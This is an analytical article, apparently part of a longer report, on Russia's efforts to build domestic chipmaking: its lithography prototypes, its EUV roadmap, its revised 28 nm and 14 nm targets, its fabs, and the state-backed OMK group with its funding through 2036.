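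ZNTC has developed a lithography machine for 150 nm. CNews learned of the prototypes from a tender for their transport, published in June 2026. In July, two prototypes were starting about four months of tests, according to Dexter (2026) in *Россия создала собственный литограф, он позволяет выпускать 150-нанометровые чипы*. The tests should have ended around November, but no results had appeared by early December.

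The machine may be most useful for making photomasks. A lithography lens that shrinks the pattern fourfold turns 150 nm lines on a mask into lines about 38 nm wide on the wafer. Masks for fine nodes also carry much smaller correction shapes, so a 150 nm machine could not make the most demanding masks. Manturov said a centre nearing completion in Zelenograd would make photomasks for successively finer nodes, eventually down to 28 nm.

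According to CNews, Russian researchers presented a technology for multi-beam lithography machines in August 2026. They expect these machines to be about 3,000 times as fast as a single-beam machine and cheaper than imported multi-beam ones. Single-beam machines are very slow, so the comparison does not show that the new machine could compete with ordinary lithography. The headline *В России разработали многолучевой литограф, который в 3000 раз быстрее обычного* (Dexter, 2026) describes the machine as already developed, but according to the article, a first prototype may appear by 2030.

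A fab also needs equipment to deposit, etch and inspect each layer. Tom's Hardware estimated in 2022 that even with its own lithography machine, Russia would be a few hundred machines short of a modern fab. ZNTC has begun work on two of the missing types: a line that coats wafers with photoresist and develops it, and a system that finds defects as small as 45 nm.

### The extreme ultraviolet plans

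Leading foundries print their finest layers with extreme ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Only ASML sells machines for this. Air and glass absorb this light, so its machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. They produce the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin.

The Institute for Physics of Microstructures, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, wants to use 11.2 nm light instead. Nikolai Chkhalo, its lead researcher on the subject, set out the idea in 2024 in *New concept for the development of high-performance X-ray lithography*. The laser would heat xenon gas instead of tin, and the mirrors would be made of thin layers of ruthenium and beryllium. With the same optics and k1, the shorter wavelength would allow features about 17% smaller than ASML's.

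In September 2025 Dmitrii Kuznetsov, a data scientist, posted the institute's roadmap on the social network X. Tom's Hardware's *Russia outlines EUV litho chipmaking tool roadmap through 2037* and Lee and Kuo, in *Russia unveils 10-year roadmap for EUV lithography development*, both relied on that post and give the same three stages:

| Years | Node | Mirrors in the projection optics | Overlay | Exposure field | Wafers per hour |
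|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2028 | 40 nm | 2 | 10 nm | up to 3 × 3 mm | more than 5 |
| 2029–2032 | 28 nm, possibly 14 nm | 4 | 5 nm | 26 × 0.5 mm | more than 50 |
| 2033–2036 | below 10 nm | 6 | 2 nm | up to 26 × 2 mm | more than 100 |

The first machine would be of little use for processors. An Elbrus-8S covers 321 square millimetres, so the machine would have to join about 36 exposures for each layer of one chip. A 200 mm wafer would take about 3,500 exposures, so at five wafers an hour the machine would have to make nearly five exposures a second, including the time to move between them. The shape of the later-stage machines' fields suggests that they would sweep a strip across the wafer, as scanners do, which would avoid this problem.

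The later machines, however, would need much more light from their sources. A good mirror for these wavelengths reflects roughly 70% of the light, so two mirrors pass on about half of it and six pass on about 12%. The final machine is supposed to process 20 times as many wafers as the first, with optics that transmit about a quarter as much of the source's light.

The institute argues that its machine would be simpler and would suit Russia's modest demand. Xenon leaves no tin debris on the optics and masks, so the machine should need less maintenance. It would also avoid the water immersion and repeated exposures that 193 nm machines need at fine nodes. Chkhalo argued in 2022 that ASML had pursued a level of productivity that only the world's largest factories need, and that nobody in Russia needs it.

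Critics object mainly to the wavelength. The industry has built its mirrors, polishing tools, light sources and photoresists for 13.5 nm, so Russia would have to develop its own versions of all of them. Lee and Kuo see no evidence that the country can mass-produce the mirrors or powerful light sources. The institute does have relevant laboratory experience. Chkhalo's paper cites its 2018 work on xenon light sources near 11 nm, its 2022 work on ruthenium-beryllium mirrors, and a 2011 description of a test stand designed for 30 nm. But the stand has not led to a production machine in the 15 years since.

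The dates have also slipped before. In 2022 the Institute of Applied Physics in Nizhny Novgorod planned a first working machine for 2024, an improved one for 2026 and a 7 nm machine for 2028, using 11.3 nm light, according to Tom's Hardware. heise credits the plan to Lobachevsky University in the same city. No machine is known to have been completed in 2024, and the first machine in the 2025 roadmap, at 40 nm, is due by 2028.

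The 2025 roadmap is probably a revision of the 2022 plan. Chkhalo spoke for the 2022 plan as a deputy director of the Institute for Physics of Microstructures, and his 2024 paper lists that institute under the same federal research centre as the Institute of Applied Physics. The target date for a machine finer than 10 nm moved from 2028 in the 2022 plan to between 2033 and 2036 in the 2025 roadmap.

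## 2022 to 2026: the factories meant to reach 28 nm

Russian lithography machines are still far from 28 nm, so a Russian factory that reaches this node in the next few years will need foreign equipment. In April 2022 the Ministry of Industry and Trade proposed mass production at 28 nm by 2030. By December 2026 no Russian factory was known to make 28 nm chips, and the plan that had publicly progressed furthest implied a date of 2031 or later.

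### The target and its revisions

The 2030 date comes from a preliminary concept for a national electronics project. ICT.Moscow's *Government Releases Preliminary Concept of New National Project* (2022), which summarises a story in the business daily Kommersant, gives a total cost of 3.19 trillion roubles and an interim target of 90 nm production in 2022. According to Shilov's *Russian Government's New Semiconductor Plan*, only 420 billion roubles (about $5 billion) was for manufacturing processes. The rest was for chip design, data centres, training and marketing. The state would also subsidise up to half the value of contracts in which large companies guaranteed to buy Russian electronics.

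The ministry was due to send the concept to the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, for approval on 22 April 2022. There is no sign that he approved it in that form. By September the ministry had an updated concept, which listed the industry's difficulties with processes below 180 nm, its lack of capacity and its weak appeal to investors (ICT.Moscow's *Ministry of Industry and Trade Prepares Updated Concept for Development of Microelectronics* (2022)). In May 2023 the government approved a concept for technological development to 2030, with 3 trillion roubles of public and private money. The concept also covered robots, drones and particle accelerators, according to www1.ru (2023). According to Interfax (2025), the main goal of the state electronics programme is for Russian electronics to have a 70% share of the Russian market by 2030, which companies could achieve without making 28 nm chips.

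In 2023, officials brought the 28 nm date forward from 2030 to 2027. Shilov's *Russia Aims to Mass Produce 28nm Chips by 2027, 14nm by 2030* reports the new dates but mostly repeats his 2022 story, including the old 28 nm date. Other accounts support the change. www1.ru's *Development of Software for Designing 28 Nm Processors to Begin in Russia* (2024) describes plans from a 2023 industry forum for 65 nm in 2026 and 14 nm by 2030.

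A year later the government's plan for chipmaking equipment was more modest. 3DTested's *Russia to spend $2.54 billion on its own chipmaking tools industry* reports that the plan aimed to produce lithography machines for 65 or 90 nm by 2030. A fab can use imported machines, so this did not formally cancel the 28 nm target, but it meant Russian equipment would not be ready for it.

| Announced | Plan | 65 nm | 28 nm | 14 nm |
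|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Preliminary national project | – | 2030 | – |
| 2023 | Plans from the autumn | 2026 | 2027 | 2030 |
| July 2024 | Electronics plan to 2030 | 2028 | – | – |
| June 2026 | Element's Tatarstan plant | – | 2031 or later | – |
| October 2026 | Draft strategy of the state-backed group OMK | – | – | by 2036 |

Chip designers also need software to draw and check a layout for a particular process. In 2024 the ministry wanted Russian software for 28 nm by 2030. According to CNews' *В России создадут САПР для проектирования чипов 28 нм* (2026), the ministry planned to launch a new tender for the work in 2026.

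### What a 28 nm fab would give MCST

At an event in Moscow in spring 2025, Konstantin Trushkin of MCST said, "We hope that such fabs will emerge between 2028 and 2030." According to 3DTested, he added that Russian fabs would not be able to make processors with Intel's x86 instruction set because nobody would grant Russia the rights. MCST does not need such permission for Elbrus because it owns the architecture.

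Owning the architecture removes a legal obstacle but not the technical ones. Trushkin said that moving a complex design to a new plant takes an experienced partner who can debug the chip and the equipment together, according to Notebookcheck's *Russia aims for homegrown 28 nm chips by 2030*. MCST thought all-Russian server processors could be ready by 2031 if a fab were running by 2028. A fab that opened in 2030 would presumably delay them until about 2033.

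A 28 nm fab would also return MCST only to the node of the Elbrus-8S and 8SV. At the transistor density of the 8S, the 16S would cover about 1,130 square millimetres, roughly a third more than a lithography machine can expose at once. MCST would have to remove cores or cache from the 16S, or split it into several chips. The 8SV would fit, but it has only about 38% of the 16S's peak performance.

### The factories

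| Factory | Node | Wafer size | Source of technology | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mikron | 180–90 nm, 65 nm planned | 200 mm | Imported machines | 65 nm by 2028 |
| NM-Tech, first line | 250 and 130 nm, 90 nm in development | 200 mm | Imported machines | Full capacity in 2028 |
| NM-Tech, second line | Probably 28 nm | 300 mm | – | – |
| Angstrem | 250–90 nm | – | Imported machines | – |
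| Element's Tatarstan plant | 55–40 nm, then 28 nm | Probably 300 mm | Chinese process suppliers | 28 nm in 2031 or later |
| OMK's new fab | 14 nm | 300 mm | – | By 2036 |

**Mikron** has the most modest target. Kommersant's sources close to the government said in 2024 that an approved plan called for mass production there at 65 nm by 2028 (www1.ru's *«Микрон» может начать производство микрочипов топологии 65 нм* (2024)). Mikron reportedly made its first 65 nm prototypes in 2013, so if it meets this date, mass production will have come 15 years after the prototypes. At 65 nm it could in principle make a chip like the four-core Elbrus-4S.

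**NM-Tech** is rebuilding a Zelenograd site left by Angstrem-T, a chipmaker that went bankrupt. In August 2026 NM-Tech told CNews that it had mastered 250 and 130 nm, was developing a 90 nm process, and would bring its 200 mm line to full capacity in 2028. The planned capacity is 3,000 wafers a month, which is small for a fab.

The state development bank VEB.RF opened a credit line of 116.4 billion roubles for NM-Tech in August 2023 to buy equipment and start production. NM-Tech has to repay the loan by the end of 2027, before its production line is due to reach full capacity. Unless the fab earns a lot while running below full capacity, NM-Tech will need an extension or new funding. Experts told CNews that besides installing the equipment, NM-Tech has to achieve stable quality and maintain its imported machines.

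NM-Tech is also building a fab for 300 mm wafers, on a separate schedule. Dexter describes the company as a participant in a project to make 28 nm chips. That project probably involves the same fab, since 28 nm production needs 300 mm wafers. If so, the fab could be ready before the Tatarstan plant, but no opening date is known.

**Angstrem**, a different company from Angstrem-T, has no known 28 nm project. SemiMedia's *Russia to invest $2.54 billion in domestic chipmaking tools by 2030* (2024) gives "65nm and 90nm" as examples of the nodes at Angstrem and Mikron, but Mikron was still only planning 65 nm that year. Angstrem matters here mainly because it is due to join OMK.

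**Element's Tatarstan plant**, called Volga, has the clearest route to 28 nm. It is to stand on 41 hectares in the Innopolis special economic zone and start with 55 to 40 nm chips. CNews' *«Элемент» строит современный завод по производству чипов 55-40 нм* (2026) cites a presentation by Rustam Khidiyatullin, who runs the project company. The presentation lists an agreed site and utility connections, a preliminary design, and a product range agreed "with all Russian design centres", which would include MCST if "all" is literal. These are preparations, although the headline describes the plant as under construction.

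Mikron is to be the technology partner, and Element has found "technology donors" in China. Mikron got its 90 nm process in a similar way, from STMicroelectronics. A ready-made process would save Element years of development, but the Chinese suppliers could face American sanctions for providing it.

*В России планируют производство 28-нанометровых чипов* (Dexter, 2026) reports that 28 nm chips will follow "через пять лет" ("in five years"), which can mean five years after the article's publication or five years after the plant opens. The first reading gives 2031 and the second a date well into the 2030s, both later than the 2030 target.

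### The United Microelectronics Company

In September 2026 Denis Manturov announced the United Microelectronics Company (OMK, from its Russian initials), based on Integral Systems, a subsidiary of the state-controlled bank Sberbank. Manturov said he had at first opposed a combined company, but the government then decided that separate companies could not manage the scale of investment required, according to Теляшев (2026), in *РФ сформирует объединенную микроэлектронную компанию*. This is plausible, because each company has a limited market and NM-Tech's loan alone is more than a quarter of what the 2022 concept set aside for manufacturing processes across the whole industry.

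Manturov also said OMK would not take over successful private companies and should not become another United Aircraft Corporation or United Shipbuilding Corporation, the state groups that combined most of their industries. Even so, OMK will bring together most of Russia's chip fabs. The day after his speech, Dexter reported that Sberbank would buy NM-Tech, following its deal for Element. In November, CNews listed Element, NM-Tech and Angstrem as parts of OMK.

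The group may also include the new photomask centre in Zelenograd. Experts told CNews that Russian-made photomasks would solve a problem with "trusted" electronics. A foreign mask maker could copy a secret design or, in principle, alter it. The centre would help MCST only if a Russian fab could make MCST's chips.

By October, Integral Systems had raised its charter capital by 110.43 billion roubles to 154.6 billion (CNews' *Микроэлектронная мегакорпорация России обогатилась на 100 миллиардов* (2026)), so OMK has been funded as well as announced. But the experts CNews consulted expected the money to go towards integration, and buying existing fabs adds no capacity.

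### The electronics levy

OMK is to receive money from a new levy on electronics. Manufacturers and importers will pay 746 roubles for a laptop or tablet, 373 for a smartphone and 37 for some other telephones. The rates are lower if the state's product-labelling system lists the device's trademark and model. Мамров (2026), in *Кабмин утвердил правила технологического сбора на электронику с 1 декабря*, gives the lower rates as 500, 250 and 25 roubles. Щукин (2026), in *Начало уплаты технологического сбора в России в конце декабря подтвердили*, gives the lower rate for other telephones as 50 roubles, which must be an error because it exceeds the full rate of 37.

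The government first planned to introduce the levy on 1 September 2026, then on 1 December. According to Российская газета's *Технологический сбор на электронику введут с 1 декабря* (2026), businesses had asked for more time because they were also introducing product labelling. In late November the government postponed the start again, to 27 December, so the levy had raised nothing by the beginning of December. Коммерсантъ's *Технологический сбор запустят с 27 декабря 2026 года вместо 1 декабря* (2026) adds that companies still wanted to test the payment system, and that they will owe no interest on late payments.

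The levy can cover only a small part of OMK's costs. The draft strategy requires 129 billion roubles in 2027 on top of Sberbank's contribution. To raise this from smartphones alone, the government would have to collect the full levy on about 346 million of them, more than two for every person in Russia. Laptops and tablets bring in more per device, but most of the money will have to come from the ordinary budget.

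### The draft strategy to 2036

Sberbank sent its strategy for OMK to the government in September 2026. CNews obtained the document, and three people confirmed it was genuine: one close to the government, one at Sberbank and one familiar with the strategy. The strategy is a draft, and by early December there was no news of the government approving it.

The plan is to invest 1.101 trillion roubles by 2036, or about $13 billion at the exchange rate of early December. Of this, 1.031 trillion would go to production, 50 billion to chip design and 20 billion to a fund for new technologies. Dexter lists the yearly amounts:

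| Period | Investment (billion roubles) | Of which Sberbank |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 142 | 10 |
| 2027 | 170 | 41 |
| 2028 | 161 | – |
| 2029 | 196 | – |
| 2030 | 101 | – |
| 2032–2036 | 262 | – |

The amounts add up to 1.032 trillion, which matches the production budget apart from rounding. This leaves nothing for 2031, so either OMK would invest nothing that year or one of the periods is wrong.

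According to CNews, OMK would build three factories. One would assemble electronic modules, such as power supplies and displays, from late 2028. Another, due in 2031, would make the bases that chips and modules are mounted on. The third would make 14 nm chips on 300 mm wafers. OMK would prepare that project and work on the manufacturing process from 2027 to 2029, then finish construction by 2036. Under the 2023 plans, 14 nm production was due in 2030.

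The spending schedule looks tight for such a fab. OMK would spend about two thirds of the production budget before 2030, while the fab was still in preparation. That leaves 363 billion roubles, or about $4.4 billion, for the fab and everything else from 2030 onwards. TSMC budgeted about $3 billion for its 16 nm fab in Nanjing, which opened in 2018, so the sum isn't absurd. But TSMC could buy the best machines from their makers and copy a process it already ran in Taiwan, and OMK can't do either.

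OMK wants up to 80% of the Russian market for special-purpose electronics, which are mainly military, up to 65% for power electronics, and up to 15% for integrated electronics in transport, industry and city infrastructure. These targets don't include server processors, but OMK also plans to make chips to other companies' designs, which is the service MCST would need.

In September CNews reported that OMK also planned to buy stakes in several Chinese chip plants so that Russian companies could make chips there without hindrance. For MCST, this could be a quicker way to get modern processors than waiting for a Russian fab due by 2036. However, a stake would not protect a Chinese plant from American sanctions, and having a Russian state-backed shareholder might make the plant an easier target.

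### The arguments over equipment, staff and demand

The case for the programme is strongest for chips that do not need a fine node. Maxim Kadakov, editor of the motoring magazine *Za Rulem*, said older chips were "quite enough" for basic computers, military purposes and cars. In www1.ru's *We won't catch up with the leaders* (2024), he accepted that Russia would not catch up with the leading manufacturers but thought limited production "better than nothing". The consultancy Strategy Partners also expects lasting demand for chips made at nodes of 90 nm and coarser in industry, cars and consumer goods.

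Defence gives the state a reason to pay for fabs that may never make a profit. According to CNews, Russia intends to master the full production cycle at home for most key types of special-purpose chips by 2036. Mishustin said at a forum in 2025 that sanctions had pushed Russian companies to develop their own skills and solutions. As evidence, he said electronics output had more than doubled in five years, to 3.4 trillion roubles (Электроника (2025)). That figure covers the whole electronics industry, so it is poor evidence of progress in chipmaking.

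Equipment remains the largest obstacle. SemiMedia reported that in 2024 only 12% of the equipment in Russian chip production was local, and that the state planned to spend more than 240 billion roubles on 110 research projects to replace the rest. Materials are another problem. According to 3DTested, the ministry's target is for Russian companies to grow silicon ingots and cut them into wafers by the end of 2026. Kadakov expected the new production to depend mainly on purchased equipment and to be clearly short of specialists.

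Customers are also short of staff, which a domestic fab would not fix. Dmitry Gusev of the security company InfoTeKS said the company had tried to use Elbrus processors six or seven years earlier but gave up because it could not find enough people to adapt its software. He wanted the state to pay for university courses before it forced companies to switch (3DTested).

Demand forecasts vary by process node. Strategy Partners' *Перспективы развития рынка микроэлектроники в РФ на горизонте до 2030 г* (2025) estimates existing Russian capacity at 106,000 wafers a year and demand in 2030 at 387,000 to 502,000, both in 200 mm equivalents. If companies completed every planned and discussed project, capacity would reach 408,000 that year, but the schedules published in 2026 make this unlikely. At full capacity, NM-Tech's 200 mm line would add only 36,000 wafers a year.

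Total demand may therefore be large enough for new fabs, but a 28 nm fab needs customers for fine-node chips. Saakyan and colleagues expected total Russian demand to double within five years, but chips below 45 nm made up a tiny part of demand in 2022. Strategy Partners is more hopeful about finer nodes and expects much of the growth to come from servers and telecoms equipment. It adds that Russian designers would first have to produce competitive chips at 65 nm and below, which they can hardly do without a fab.

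In Sberbank's most optimistic scenario, the companies in OMK would reach revenue of 2.56 trillion roubles (CNews' *Россия заработает 2,56 триллиона на своих чипах* (2026)). That is more than twice the 1.089 trillion that Strategy Partners, in its optimistic case, forecasts for the entire Russian component market in 2030. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Sberbank's scenarios run to 2036 and OMK's revenue would also include modules and perhaps finished equipment.

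In July 2026 the government cut its 2030 target for Russian electronics in public administration from 80% to 58.7%, according to CNews, reducing the demand it can guarantee. In *russia Has Officially Admitted the Failure of Its “Electronic Sovereignty” Initiative* (2026), the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine blames a lack of money. The agency is a party to the war, but Interfax also reported that planned Russian subsidies for developing electronic components and modules would fall from 24.8 billion roubles in 2025 to 10.2 billion in 2026. The lower target is especially bad for MCST, because government agencies are among the few customers with a reason to choose Elbrus over a faster foreign processor.
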